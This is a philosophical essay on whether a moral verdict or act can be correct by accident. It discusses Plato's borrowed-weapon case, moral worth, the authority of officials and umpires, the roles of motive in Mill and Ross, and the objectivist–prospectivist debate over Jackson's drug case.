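# Whether a moral judgement can be correct by accident

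## Four questions to ask about one moral verdict

Someone who answers a moral question by guessing, by repeating a friend's opinion, or by settling on the answer they want for selfish reasons may still be correct. Philosophers call such an answer correct by accident because it is true, but how the person reached it has no bearing on its truth. In the theory of knowledge, they ask what the lucky believer lacks, and in ethics, they ask whether a person who does right by luck deserves any praise.

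In Plato's *Republic* (Paul Shorey's 1930 translation), Cephalus, a rich old man, says that wealth helps a good man die with no debts to gods or men. Socrates asks whether justice is simply telling the truth and paying back what one has received. Suppose a man takes weapons from a friend who is in his right mind, and the friend later goes mad and demands them back. Socrates presumes everyone would admit that the man ought not to return them, and Cephalus agrees. The example probably had more force for its first readers than it does now because, as Shorey notes, banks were rare in antiquity and returning a deposit was the typical instance of just conduct.

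A little later Socrates and Polemarchus, who takes over the argument from Cephalus, agree that the deposit is still due to its owner "in a sense". Polemarchus adds that friends owe each other good and no evil, and they take this to mean that returning a deposit does not give a friend his due if it harms him. So the case involves two considerations, the owner's claim to his property and the harm that returning it would cause.

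This version of Plato's case has only one weapon and adds five judges, who all say that the borrower should not return it. The coin-tosser had no idea and tossed a coin. The copier repeated what a neighbour said. The coveter wants to keep the weapon, though he also sees the danger. The loan-denier reasons from the false principle that nobody ever needs to repay a loan. The weigher compares the danger with the owner's claim and concludes that the danger matters more.

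Is the five judges' verdict correct? How did each judge reach it? How well placed is each judge to know the truth (philosophers call this epistemic standing)? And does each judge deserve credit for getting it right? The answer to the first question is the same for all five judges, but the answers to the other three differ.

### The verdict, the judging and the act

The word "judgement" can mean either what a person concludes or the mental act of concluding it. "Verdict" is the better word for what a person concludes, in this case that the borrower should not return the weapon. Each of the five judges performs a separate act of judging, with a different cause, but they all reach the same verdict. That verdict is correct if the borrower should not return the weapon.

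So whether a verdict is correct by accident depends on the particular act of judging that produced it. The same verdict can be accidentally correct when the coin-tosser reaches it but not when the weigher does.

"Right", unlike "correct", applies to acts. A borrower may correctly judge that he should keep the weapon, but then wrongly hand it over because the shouting frightens him. Another borrower may mistakenly conclude that he has to return the weapon, but keep it out of spite. He still does what he ought to do, at least as far as the weapon is concerned. Many people who make a moral judgement never act at all, such as a neighbour who watches from a window and is correct about what the borrower should do.

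### Three ways of being correct by accident

How a judge reached a verdict depends on the operative reason, the consideration that actually led the judge to it. This may differ from the stated reason, which the judge gives when asked. Any of the five could mention the danger, and the coin-tosser might well do so out of embarrassment.

The coin-tosser is correct by chance. The philosopher Jessica Isserow describes a similar case in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident* (2018). Cara is wholly unsure whether she has a duty to donate to famine relief, so she flips a coin, tails for yes and heads for no. It lands tails and she donates. Isserow's diagnosis is that Cara has little if any insight into what makes the donation right, although she sincerely wants to do her duty. Cara's answer is correct by chance even though it wasn't unlikely to be correct, since a fair coin gives the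 correct answer to a yes-or-no question half the time.

Chance may play no part in the copier's correct verdict. If his neighbour is careful and has seen the state the owner is in, that explains why the copier gets it right. But the explanation depends on the neighbour, and the copier would have repeated the opposite verdict just as readily if the neighbour had given it.

Aristotle claims in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people become just by doing just acts. He considers the objection that anyone who does just acts must already be just, as anyone who produces correct grammar must already be a grammarian. He replies that this does not hold even for grammar, because a person can produce something grammatical "either by chance or at the suggestion of another". He is a grammarian only if he produces it from his own knowledge of grammar. A pupil taking dictation can write a faultless sentence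 without that knowledge, and a teacher could not detect the lack from the sentence alone. The coin-tosser and the copier likewise reached a correct verdict about the weapon without the relevant knowledge. Imitation is not always a fault, though. Elsewhere in the work, Aristotle quotes Hesiod's ranking, in which the best man knows things for himself, the man who listens to good advice is still good, and only the man who does neither is useless.

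An act can also be right by accident, without luck or other people being involved, when its motive has no connection with the moral question, however dependable the result. Isserow imagines a rescuer who saves someone only because the person owes her money. She fully intends the rescue, but given her motive, it is an accident that what she does is right. Keshav Singh, in *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality*, makes a related point about Immanuel Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices because they are good for business. Singh argues that even if self-interest led the shopkeeper to do the right thing with extreme reliability, he would earn no credit for the act's being right.

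Whether the coveter belongs here depends on what moved him. He wants the weapon and he sees the danger, and either could have produced his verdict. A natural test is to ask what he would have concluded if the owner had come back calm and sober. Isserow explains that a hypothetical case like this matters only as evidence about the motive a person actually had. Suppose a woman dives into dangerous rapids to save her poodle. If she would not have dived without an audience, that counts against her, because it suggests she was really after acclaim, but it doesn't matter if she would not have dived for a heavier dog.

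Suppose the owner is calm. The weigher says that the borrower should return the weapon. The loan-denier says that the borrower should keep it, and so does the coveter, if greed moved him. The coin-tosser gives whichever answer the coin lands on. The copier repeats what the neighbour says, and if the neighbour happens to be the weigher, the copier passes the test without having noticed the danger. So the test is useful, but a judge can pass it without understanding the case.

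The loan-denier does not fit neatly under chance, imitation or stray motives, because he neither guesses nor copies, and he honestly wants the answer. His mistake is in his premise, which Socrates and Polemarchus in effect reject when they agree that the deposit is still due in a sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* lists reasoning from false premises as one way to reach a true belief by luck, along with guesswork, wishful thinking and testimony from a speaker who meant to mislead but unwittingly told the truth. The loan-denier is closest to the greedy coveter, because each bases his verdict on a consideration unrelated to the danger that makes it correct.

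### What the judge knows

On the traditional account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, a person knows something when it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. Truth is required because nobody can know what is false. Justification means good support, such as evidence or sound reasoning, and on most current views it need not be conclusive. The encyclopedia's *Moral Epistemology* applies this account to ethics, treating moral knowledge as, roughly, justified true moral belief. This presupposes that moral beliefs can be true or false, which some philosophers deny.

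An example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows what justification adds to a true belief. Dylan believes that the top card of a shuffled deck is the jack of hearts, merely because he is fond of jacks. The dealer turns the card over, and it is the jack of hearts. Dylan's belief was true all along, but it was a lucky guess until he saw the card, which gave him the justification he needed for knowledge.

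Plato had already applied the distinction to judges in court. In the *Theaetetus* (Harold North Fowler's 1921 translation), Socrates considers a court trying a robbery without eyewitnesses. In the short time the water-clock allows, the speakers cannot teach the judges what happened, but they can persuade them. If they persuade them of the truth, the judges pass a correct judgement on hearsay, without knowledge. Socrates concludes that true opinion and knowledge must be different, since otherwise the best of judges could never have true opinion without knowledge.

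The answers vary more in the borrowed-weapon case than in the courtroom case. The coin-tosser has no support for his verdict and may not believe it, since a person can go along with a coin while remaining undecided. The copier has support only if he has good reason to trust his neighbour. The coveter has excellent evidence, but a person can have good grounds for a belief and hold it for other reasons. If greed settled the matter, his verdict was not based on the evidence.

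The loan-denier is harder to classify. If he made his principle up, he has no justification. If he learned it from a teacher he had every reason to trust, he may have some justification for his verdict, which is also true, but it would still be odd to say that he knows it. Edmund Gettier made cases with this structure famous in 1963, and many philosophers have since looked for a further condition for knowledge, such as safety, which requires that the belief could not easily have been false. The weigher has seen the danger and understood how it bears on the question, so if any of them knows that the borrower should keep the weapon, he does.

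### Whether the judge deserves credit

A person who does the right thing complies with a moral standard, but Singh separately asks whether that success is attributable to her. If it is, philosophers say her act has moral worth. In his example, Dora goes to a concert because misleading evidence has convinced her that the proceeds will go to charity, which they won't. Going is still the right thing to do, because she promised a friend she would come, but she has forgotten the promise. Singh allows that Dora deserves some credit for her generous motive, but none for the rightness of what she did. Much the same is true of the loan-denier and his verdict, if he reasoned in good faith.

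Aristotle explains how credit of this kind differs from skill. After using grammar to answer the objection, he says that the arts and the virtues are not really alike. The products of an art have their goodness in themselves, but a person acts justly only if, besides doing the right sort of act, he has knowledge, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm character. This is why ulterior motives matter in ethics and hardly matter in grammar. A grammarian who writes a sentence for a fee is no less a grammarian, and the sentence is just as grammatical. A man who returns a deposit only because he fears a lawsuit has done a just act, but not as a just man would do it. The verdict about the weapon is like the sentence because its correctness does not depend on anyone's character, but credit for reaching it is more like virtue.

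Credit does not simply follow knowledge, either. Kant's shopkeeper may know that fair prices are right and still charge them only for the profit. Conversely, Isserow describes John, who sees a child drowning and is unsure whether a rescue would violate duties he has to himself. He is justifiably only slightly more confident than not that morality requires him to help, but he jumps in and saves her. His confidence is too low for knowledge, but Isserow thinks it would be harsh to deny him praise, given how much he was willing to risk to do what was right.

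Philosophers disagree about how much a judge must take into account to earn credit. Singh describes Anna, who tells a friend a painful truth because she cares deeply about honesty and not at all about the friend's feelings. Telling the truth is right on balance, but Singh denies Anna credit because she never weighed honesty against those feelings. A sixth judge who saw the danger of returning the weapon but gave no thought to the owner's claim would be in Anna's position. Isserow requires only that a person act from a morally relevant concern and do so competently, which takes a justified belief about what she ought to do. If this standard also applies to verdicts, the sixth judge could meet it, provided he had good reason to think the danger settled the matter.

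## Why a verdict can be correct whatever the judge's reasons

There is a short argument for thinking that the differences between the five judges could not have affected whether their verdict was correct.

1. A verdict is correct if, and only if, the case is morally as the judge says it is.
2. What makes the case so are features of the act and its circumstances.
3. How a third party came to judge the act is not normally one of those features.
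4. So the verdict's correctness does not normally depend on the judge's reasons or knowledge.

The first premise is that moral claims can be taken at face value. *Moral Realism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) compares the claim that Nigel has an obligation to keep his promise to the claim that Nyx is a black cat. The claim about Nigel is true only if he has that obligation, just as the claim about Nyx is true only if Nyx is a black cat. Some philosophers reject this reading of moral claims.

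In the borrowed-weapon case, the relevant features include the owner's madness and the harm he could do, which count against returning the weapon, and his ownership of it, which counts in favour. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent's motive or information is also relevant, but the agent here is the borrower, not a neighbour who watches from a window.

The owner is just as dangerous whether the neighbour tosses a coin or thinks for an hour. If the owner recovers overnight and the neighbour repeats his verdict the next morning for the same reasons, the verdict will be incorrect. The philosopher Garrett Cullity (2011) similarly observes in *Moral judgement* that the wrongness of human trafficking is not a feature of the person who judges it wrong.

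An answer in arithmetic can also be correct however someone reached it. Suppose a teacher asks her class to add 47 and 38. One pupil guesses 85. Another forgets to carry the one, then counts 4 and 3 as 8, and also writes 85 because the two mistakes cancel out. The teacher may give neither pupil any marks for working, but both answers are correct. Ethics may differ from arithmetic in other ways, such as lacking an agreed method for checking answers. But guesses about numbers and tomorrow's weather can be correct, so anyone who thinks a moral guess cannot be correct needs to explain why moral questions are different.

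### What follows from the judges' agreement

The weigher's and the coin-tosser's verdicts are either both correct or both incorrect, because they express the same proposition, that a particular borrower should not return the weapon at a particular moment. If the coin made only the coin-tosser's verdict incorrect, that proposition would be both correct and incorrect. A moral proposition cannot be both, any more than a descriptive one can. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* gives the example that the same action cannot be good and bad at the same time.

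A passer-by who says that the borrower should return the weapon contradicts the weigher and the coin-tosser, who both say he should not. If the coin-tosser's verdict were false because he relied on a coin, the passer-by's statement would be correct. But the same statement would also be incorrect, because it denies the weigher's verdict, which is true.

An opponent could reply that correctness belongs to each act of judging, so the weigher judges correctly but the coin-tosser does not. People sometimes talk this way, as when a teacher says that a pupil didn't do a sum correctly even though the pupil got the right answer, 85. But the opponent is then discussing how well someone thought about the weapon, whereas the borrower wanted to know whether to return it.

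This reply also faces a difficulty from the philosopher Peter Geach's observation, cited in the encyclopedia, that people can use the same proposition with or without asserting it. Consider the sentence "If the borrower should not return the weapon, he should not tell the owner where it is." A person can accept this without having reached any verdict about the weapon, so the "if" clause has no judge whose reasons could matter. But the clause must express the same proposition that the coin-tosser asserts. Otherwise nobody could combine the sentence with the coin-tosser's verdict to infer that the borrower should not tell the owner where the weapon is.

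The argument from agreement works only if the judges actually agree. If the loan-denier meant only that the borrower may keep the weapon, his verdict would be weaker than the weigher's, and one could be correct and the other incorrect without contradiction.

### Two meanings of "justification"

Someone might still object that a moral verdict needs a justification and that the coin-tosser has none. Cullity, in *As You Were?* (2006), distinguishes two meanings of "the justification of a moral judgement". Constitutive justification is whatever makes the content of the judgement true. If an act is wrong because it causes distress, the distress is the constitutive justification of the judgement that the act is wrong. Epistemic justification is the warrant a person has for making the judgement.

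A verdict can be true without the judge having any warrant for it, and the reverse is also possible. A neighbour who hears from several reliable people that the owner has gone mad may be warranted in thinking that the borrower should keep the weapon. If the owner is in fact sane, her verdict is false. The danger makes the coin-tosser's verdict true, but he has no warrant for it.

The objection depends on using both meanings of "justification" at once. Its premises are that a correct verdict must have a justification and that the coin-tosser's verdict has none, and its conclusion is that his verdict is not correct. If "justification" means what makes the content true, the danger is the verdict's justification. If it means the judge's warrant, the coin-tosser has none, but whether a correct verdict needs warrant is the point in dispute. The same confusion can give a lucky judge undeserved credit.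 If the owner attacks someone with another weapon, the coin-tosser may say that events have justified him, but they show only that there was good reason to keep the weapon from the owner.

People can easily confuse what makes a verdict correct with the judge's ground for believing it, because a good judge often gives both in one sentence. When the borrower asks why he should not return the weapon, the weigher replies that the owner might hurt someone. That risk makes the verdict correct, and it is also the weigher's ground for believing it. Cullity thinks that when an act merely seems wrong to someone, and the matter is important or controversial, they should try to say what makes it wrong. If they have warrant for believing that the act is dishonest, for example, they will also have warrant for judging it wrong. But he allows that a person who can't say what is wrong may still have some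 warrant, for instance if there have usually turned out to be good reasons behind their past intuitions.

If the borrower had taken the coin-tosser's word as evidence, he loses that evidence when he finds out about the coin, but he gains no evidence that he should return the weapon. Cullity makes a similar point about evolutionary explanations of morality. If scientists can explain why people make a moral judgement without assuming that it is true, this is an objection to treating the fact that people make it as evidence for its truth, but it does not show that the judgement is false.

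### Verdicts about one's own judging

How a person judges is sometimes part of what they are judging. Suppose the coveter says, "I am being fair to the owner." If he decided out of greed, he is incorrect. The weigher could say the same words and be correct, but this doesn't undermine the argument from agreement, because each man is talking about himself.

Even so, the coveter's greed matters here only because his verdict is about it. Suppose he later wonders whether greed made him unfair, tosses a coin to decide, and concludes that it did. His conclusion is correct because greed did make him unfair, and the coin toss has no bearing on whether it is correct. So most verdicts about one's own motives are no exception to the conclusion, as long as one distinguishes the judging they are about from the judging that produced them.

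However, the way a judge reaches a verdict sometimes does determine whether it is correct. Suppose a man asks himself whether he is taking this very question seriously enough, and tosses a coin for the answer. It lands tails, meaning no, and he is correct because he used a coin. The same answer would have been false if he had reached it after an hour of honest reflection. He was still lucky that the coin didn't land heads. This exception applies only to his own verdict. If his wife says that he isn't taking the question seriously enough, she is correct even if she is guessing.

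### Verdicts that change the case

Giving a verdict can also help to make it true. Suppose the owner is calm until a neighbour shouts from the window that nobody should give that man a weapon, and the insult enrages him. The verdict was incorrect when the neighbour began to shout, but a minute later the borrower should keep the weapon. The shout could have had this effect whatever the neighbour's reasons, even if he had been joking.

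People in authority deliberately change what others ought to do. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, John Searle calls utterances such as "I appoint you chairman" "declarations", meaning that they bring about what the speaker announces. They usually require an institution, such as a church or a state, and a speaker who holds the right position in it. In *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, Kenneth Himma quotes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz on how such a person's decision can create a reason for action, so that people ought to do as the authority says "because he says so".

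Suppose a magistrate with power over disputed property orders the borrower to keep the weapon in his own house. Before the order, he could just as well have left it with the owner's brother, but now he must keep it himself. Even if the magistrate chose between the two houses by tossing a coin, her order may still bind him, unless the rules of her office make its validity depend on her reasons, as they do when courts set aside an agency's decision because of the reasons the agency gave. Without such a rule, his obligation depends on her having given the order and on her authority to give it, not on her reasons.

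The magistrate's authority does not make her infallible either. Raz holds that authorities should base their directives on reasons that already apply to the people who must follow them. If she had ordered the borrower to give the weapon back, she would have been mistaken about what he should do apart from her order, whether or not he should then obey it.

A coin toss can create an obligation. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) uses the term "pure procedural justice" for situations that have a fair procedure but no independent standard for the correct result. His example is a series of fair bets. Any resulting distribution of the money is fair, provided that people actually placed the bets and nobody cheated. A criminal trial is different because the defendant's guilt does not depend on the trial, so a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent man.

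The question of whether to return the weapon is like the trial. But suppose two neighbours have equally good reasons for not wanting to guard the weapon overnight, and they agree to toss a coin for it. The loser should guard it, because of the toss and their agreement to abide by it. A third neighbour who hasn't heard about the toss and guesses who should guard the weapon may be correct by chance, in the same way as the original coin-tosser.

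### The scorer and the sergeant

Some official rulings both report a fact and settle what people must do about it. Searle's example is an umpire who calls a baseball player out. Once any appeal has failed, the player is out for the purposes of the game, but we can still ask whether a fielder tagged him off base. So an umpire can lie in making a call, whereas a ruler cannot lie in declaring war.

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagines a game in which the players first keep score themselves by applying a scoring rule, then bring in an official scorer and make his rulings final. Hart accepts that the score is now whatever the scorer says it is, but only in the sense that nobody can challenge him within the game. The scorer still has a duty to apply the same scoring rule. He may be drunk, or make an honest mistake, and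 record a run when the batsman never moved. Hart concludes that the scorer's rulings are final but not infallible.

A drunk scorer can also be correct by accident. If he records a run without looking up, and the batsman did complete one, the record is accurate. His reasons don't change whether the batsman scored. The players must also count the run whatever his reasons were, because his ruling is final.

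Andrej Kristan objects in *A Paradox of Hart's Fallible Finality* that if final decisions can be mistaken, it is sometimes legally correct to do what is not legally correct. He considers three ways of solving the problem and concludes that none supports Hart's distinction. In the scorer's case, at least, "correct" and "not correct" seem to describe different acts, so they don't contradict each other. The scorer should not have recorded the run, but the players should count it now that he has.

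Hart compares this game with one he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the scorer decides. Before he rules, the players can only predict what he will say. The independence argument does not apply to his ruling, because there is no correct score for it to match. Hart denies that ordinary games and legal systems work like this. Their rules have a core of settled meaning, although they also have unclear areas in which an official has to choose.

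Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, discusses the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's example of a lieutenant who tells a sergeant to choose men for a patrol. If the order is to take the five most experienced, the sergeant could draw lots and still choose correctly if the lots fell on those five. If the order is to pick any five, no choice of five is incorrect by the lieutenant's standard. Dworkin adds that standards of rationality, fairness and effectiveness would still apply to the sergeant.

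These standards can apply to the sergeant's reasons as well as to his choice. According to Geoffrey Shaw, in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, Hart argued in 1956 that discretion is a reasoned and constrained way of deciding, between arbitrary choice and the application of a definite rule. If that is correct, a sergeant who picks five men out of spite has misused his discretion, even if a fair-minded sergeant might have picked the same five. Whether he decided properly therefore depends partly on his reasons. But this is a fact about the sergeant, and other people's verdicts about him can be correct whatever their own reasons are. A soldier who calls the choice spiteful only because he wants to get out of the patrol is correct if the sergeant did act from spite.

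## Whether an act's rightness depends on the agent's motive or information

Someone who has borrowed a weapon should keep it if its owner has gone mad and might hurt someone. But he might keep it out of spite, or without knowing that the owner is mad. If the rightness of keeping it depends only on the danger and the owner's claim to the weapon, he does the right thing by accident. If it also depends on his motive or information, he may not do the right thing at all, even by accident.

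Philosophers call the facts that make an act right its right-making features. The more facts about the agent's mind they include among these features, the fewer acts can be right by accident. If an act were right only when the agent did it for good reasons and with full knowledge of the facts, hardly any act could be right by accident.

### Mill's two rescuers

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, held that a man who saves someone from drowning does what is right even if he only hopes to be paid for it. Mill judged acts by the happiness they tend to produce, and the drowning person benefits equally whatever the rescuer's motive. He held that the motive has nothing to do with the morality of the act, though it has much to do with the worth of the agent. He thought that people do ninety-nine hundredths of what they do from motives other than duty, and that this is fine as long as duty does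 not forbid the act.

The clergyman J. Llewellyn Davies objected with the case of a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape him. The tyrant pulls him out, but only so that he can torture him. Davies asked whether it would be helpful to call that rescue morally right. Mill replied in a footnote that the tyrant has done a different act from an ordinary rescuer, rather than the same act from a worse motive, because pulling the man out is only the first step of something far worse than leaving him to drown. Mill distinguished the intention, what the agent wills to do, from the motive, the feeling that makes him will it. He held that the morality of the act depends entirely on the intention, and that the motive matters only if it makes a difference to the act.

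This reply leaves it unclear where an act ends. Suppose the tyrant drops dead on the deck and his enemy sails home. Mill could say that the tyrant began an atrocious act and never finished it. But it seems just as natural to say that he ought to have pulled the man out, though he planned a second act, the torture, that he ought not to do. If the torture was certain to follow, it might have been kinder to let the man drown, but that would be because of the torture. The tyrant's intention would matter mainly as a sign that the torture was coming.

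Davies's second example is close to the borrowed weapon. A man breaks a trust he received from a friend, because carrying it out would fatally injure the friend. Davies asked whether a utilitarian must call this as much a crime as a betrayal from the meanest motive. By Mill's distinction, a borrower who keeps the weapon to protect his friend wills the same thing as one who keeps it to annoy him, namely that the weapon stay where it is. Their acts are equally right, although we think worse of the second man. If he also plans to sell the weapon, he wills something more, and Mill could judge his act differently.

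### Ross's selfish debtor

W. D. Ross thought that duty concerns acts and never motives, and he gave several arguments for this. In *The General Nature of What Is Right*, a chapter of *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), he discusses a man who pays a debt solely to avoid legal action, and another who pays to tempt his creditor into reckless speculation with the money. Ross thought that both men had done what they ought, though it is natural to say that neither had.

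Ross argues that nobody has a duty to act from a good motive, partly because people can have a duty to do only what they can choose to do. A man can choose to pay a debt today, but he cannot choose to have a sense of justice today, only cultivate one over time. In *The Right and the Morally Good*, a 2007 commentary on an earlier version of the argument, Roger Crisp objects that some people already have the good motive, and Ross has not shown that they have no duty to act from it. In the later version, Ross considers someone who wants to help one person and to hurt another, and can do either. This person should certainly do the kind act, but Ross thinks it is his duty because it would help someone. The kindly motive, which he has anyway, is in Ross's view no part of what he has to choose.

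Ross also argues that a duty to act from a sense of duty would lead to a regress. Suppose a man's duty is to pay his debt from a sense of duty. To have that motive, he must think that paying the debt is his duty. But on this theory that thought is false, because his duty also includes paying from the correct motive. If we correct the thought by adding the motive, he pays from the sense that it is his duty to pay from the sense that it is his duty to pay. This longer thought still ends with a duty simply to pay, so it needs the same correction, and so on without end.

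Crisp replies that "his duty is to pay" and "his duty is to pay from a sense of duty" conflict only if each is meant as a complete account of his duty. A theorist can include the motive in the complete account without requiring the man to think about it. For example, a virtue theorist can say that people should help others out of concern for them, but should not think about that concern as they help. The regress also arises only when the required motive is the sense of duty. Ross admitted this, but thought it would be paradoxical for duty to require a lesser motive and never the sense of duty, which he ranked highest. Crisp notes that many philosophers would now rank concern for others higher.

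Another of Ross's arguments avoids these difficulties. A conscientious man who asks what his duty is already intends to do it because it is his duty. His motive will be the same whichever act he picks, so it cannot make one act his duty rather than another. Ross also imagines a man choosing between two acts. One would give a lot of pleasure to many people and a little pain to someone he dislikes, and he knows that he would partly enjoy causing the pain. The other would give much less pleasure and hurt nobody. If motives counted, he would have to weigh the impurity of his motive against the extra pleasure. Ross thinks that people just ask which act does more good.

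This argument is convincing about how a conscientious person should deliberate, but weaker about everyone else. A bad motive might still make an act wrong when the agent never asked what his duty was.

Ross did not think that people should ignore their motives. In one story, Plato told a slave that he would have punished him but for his own anger. Ross explains that Plato could not trust his judgement while he was angry, so he thought it safer to wait. Plato's anger would be a reason to doubt his verdict about the punishment, but it would not itself make the punishment wrong.

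Ross concludes that a debtor who repays for selfish reasons does his duty, as a conscientious debtor does, but does it "as it were by accident". His payment has no moral worth, and he has probably neglected the separate duty of cultivating better motives. On Ross's view, therefore, many acts can be right by accident.

### When the motive seems to be part of the wrong

Virtue ethicists explain right action by reference to good character, but not all of them make the agent's motive decisive. Michael Slote does so in *Morals from Motives* (2001), where he holds that an act is acceptable if it comes from a good motive such as benevolence, or at least not from a bad one. A borrower who keeps a weapon from its mad owner out of spite therefore acts wrongly. But it is hard to say what he should do instead, since he should not return the weapon and, as Ross would add, he cannot get rid of his spite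 on the spot.

Rosalind Hursthouse, in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), defines a right act as one that a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. A virtuous person would keep the weapon, so the spiteful borrower seems to do the right thing by accident after all. He would fail only if acting as she would required acting for her reasons. Aristotle distinguishes doing a just act from doing it as a just man would, which suggests that a person can do the first without the second.

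Intentions matter in a different way under the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. According to the doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a foreseen harm for the sake of a sufficiently important good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as an end or as a means. In the usual example, one pilot bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will also kill children in a nearby hospital. Another pilot drops the same bombs on the same place in order to kill the children and demoralise the enemy. If the doctrine is true, the first pilot may have acted permissibly, but the second acted wrongly, and the fact that the factory was a legitimate target does not make his act right by accident.

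Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Self-Defense* (1991), imagines a pilot asking whether he may drop the bombs. She thinks it would be very odd to answer that it depends on his intention. He needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war, and he can't learn about them by examining his own intentions. Defenders of the doctrine can reply that intentions affect what people do next. If the children had left the hospital, the second pilot would have looked for them elsewhere. But Thomson's supporters can condemn that further attack without condemning the first, just as one can condemn the tyrant for torturing a man without objecting to his pulling the man out of the sea.

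In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), T. M. Scanlon suggests why the doctrine is nonetheless appealing. People can ask whether an act is permissible, or whether the agent decided about it as he should have. The second pilot decided appallingly, and it is easy to mistake this for a reason why nobody may bomb the factory. Scanlon also discusses an act's meaning, which is the significance that the agent's reasons have for other people. He accepts that these reasons can sometimes affect whether the act is permissible, for example in cases of racial discrimination.

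Discrimination is a harder case for Mill and Ross than the tyrant is. Suppose two employers each choose between two equally good applicants, one black and one white. One tosses a coin, and the white applicant wins. The other hires the white applicant because he despises black people. Each made an appointment he could have made fairly, but the second wronged the applicant he turned down. A defender of Ross could say that the wrong lies in how the employer decided, just as the sergeant who picks a patrol out of spite misuses his discretion. But it would be strange to tell the rejected applicant that the employer did nothing wrong in rejecting her and only went about it badly.

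Insults are easier for Mill to explain. Saying "Well done" to a colleague who has just failed may be kind or mocking. If the speaker wants to humiliate her, humiliating her is what he wills to do, so Mill can treat the kind remark and the mocking one as different acts with different intentions.

In *Motive and Rightness* (2011), Steven Sverdlik argues that motives sometimes make the difference between a right act and a wrong one, and that consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, can explain this better than Kantians can. This limited role for motives seems to fit the examples best. The paid rescuer, like Kant's shopkeeper, does the right thing by accident, because his greed takes nothing away from the man he saves. But the contempt behind the racist employer's decision is part of what the applicant can complain about.

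### Facts, evidence and beliefs

An agent with a perfectly good motive may still be ignorant of something important. The Philosophers' Magazine illustrates the problem with someone who takes a sweet from a baby and throws it in the dirt for fun. Unknown to him, the sweet contains a deadly poison, so he has saved the baby's life. Has he acted wrongly? The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), answers by distinguishing several senses of "wrong". He defines them in terms of an ordinary sense, which roughly means that one mustn't do the act:

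- An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent knew all the morally relevant facts.
- It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent believed what the available evidence gives decisive reasons to believe, and those beliefs were true.
- It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent's actual beliefs about the relevant facts were true.

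"Right" has three corresponding senses. Throwing the sweet away was right in the fact-relative sense and wrong in the belief-relative sense. It was also right in the evidence-relative sense if the wrapper had a warning that he failed to take in, but wrong in that sense if there was no warning.

The magazine article discusses whether a single sense of "wrong" would be enough if people added a phrase such as "given only what she knew", and concludes that this is doubtful. A promise binds someone only if nobody forced her to make it, so there may be no answer to what she ought to do given only that she promised.

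In *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, Michael Zimmerman (2007) compares three views using Ross's example of a man who has promised to return a borrowed book by Friday. In 1930, Ross thought the man's duty was to get the book to its owner, so he has done his duty only if it arrives, no matter how carefully or carelessly he packs it. By 1939, Ross thought the duty was only to try. Zimmerman thinks the man should do whatever is most likely to get the book there. So a careless packer whose parcel arrives does his duty by accident on Ross's first view, but not on Zimmerman's if he could have packed it better.

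Few philosophers now accept that rightness depends only on what the agent believes he should do. As Zimmerman points out, a vile act would then be right whenever the agent believed it was the best one, and a person with no beliefs on the matter would have no obligations. It would also be pointless for a worried person to try to find out what he ought to do, since he would only have to consult his own opinion. The main dispute is between objectivists, who think rightness depends on the facts, and prospectivists, who think it depends on what is reasonable given the agent's evidence.

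### The doctor with three drugs

In *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (2013), Elinor Mason quotes a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson that has become central to this dispute. Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without completely curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

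Suppose that relief from A has a value of 80, a complete cure 100, and John's death −1000. B is as likely to kill him as to cure him, so its expected value is half of 100 plus half of −1000, which is −450. The same is true of C. Suppose also that B is in fact the cure.

| Drug | Expected value on Jill's evidence | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 |
| B | −450 | 100 |
| C | −450 | −1000 |

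Almost everyone agrees that Jill should give A. B would have a higher expected value only if she were more than 98 per cent sure that it was the cure. The exact figures are not important. Holly Smith's *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (2011) sets out Zimmerman's own version, in which a complete cure is worth 50, a partial cure 40 and death −100. Each risky drug then has an expected value of −25, so the safe drug is still clearly the one to choose.

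Now suppose that Jill tosses a coin, gives John drug B, and cures him. Was it right to prescribe it?

An objectivist says that Jill's act was right, because B was the best drug for him. G. E. Moore, who held this view, discussed similar cases of recklessness. A driver who fails to slow down at a crossroads may deserve blame, but he has not done wrong if no car was coming. Jill, too, would have done the right thing by accident and would deserve blame for how she did it.

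Peter Graham, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* (2021), shows how sharply an objectivist can separate wrongness from blame. Chen can help Gomez look for her wallet by turning on the light. All Chen's evidence suggests that this is harmless, but someone has wired the switch to a bomb that will kill twenty people. An objectivist says that flipping the switch would be wrong, although nobody could blame Chen for it. She would even deserve blame for not flipping it, since as far as she knows she would be refusing to help for no reason. Graham compares her to someone who takes another person's identical jacket by mistake. That person has violated the owner's rights, but it would make no sense to be indignant with them.

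Jill's case is more awkward for objectivists than Chen's, because Jill knows that A is not the best drug. They have to say that she should, in some sense, knowingly do what is wrong. Graham's solution, as Thomas Hurka reports it, is that a person should try to avoid serious wrongs rather than wrongs of any kind. Giving A is certain to be wrong, but only slightly, since it falls 20 short of the best result. Giving B or C has an even chance of falling 1100 short, an expected shortfall of 550. So a conscientious objectivist would also choose A, and would disagree with a prospectivist only about whether that choice was slightly wrong.

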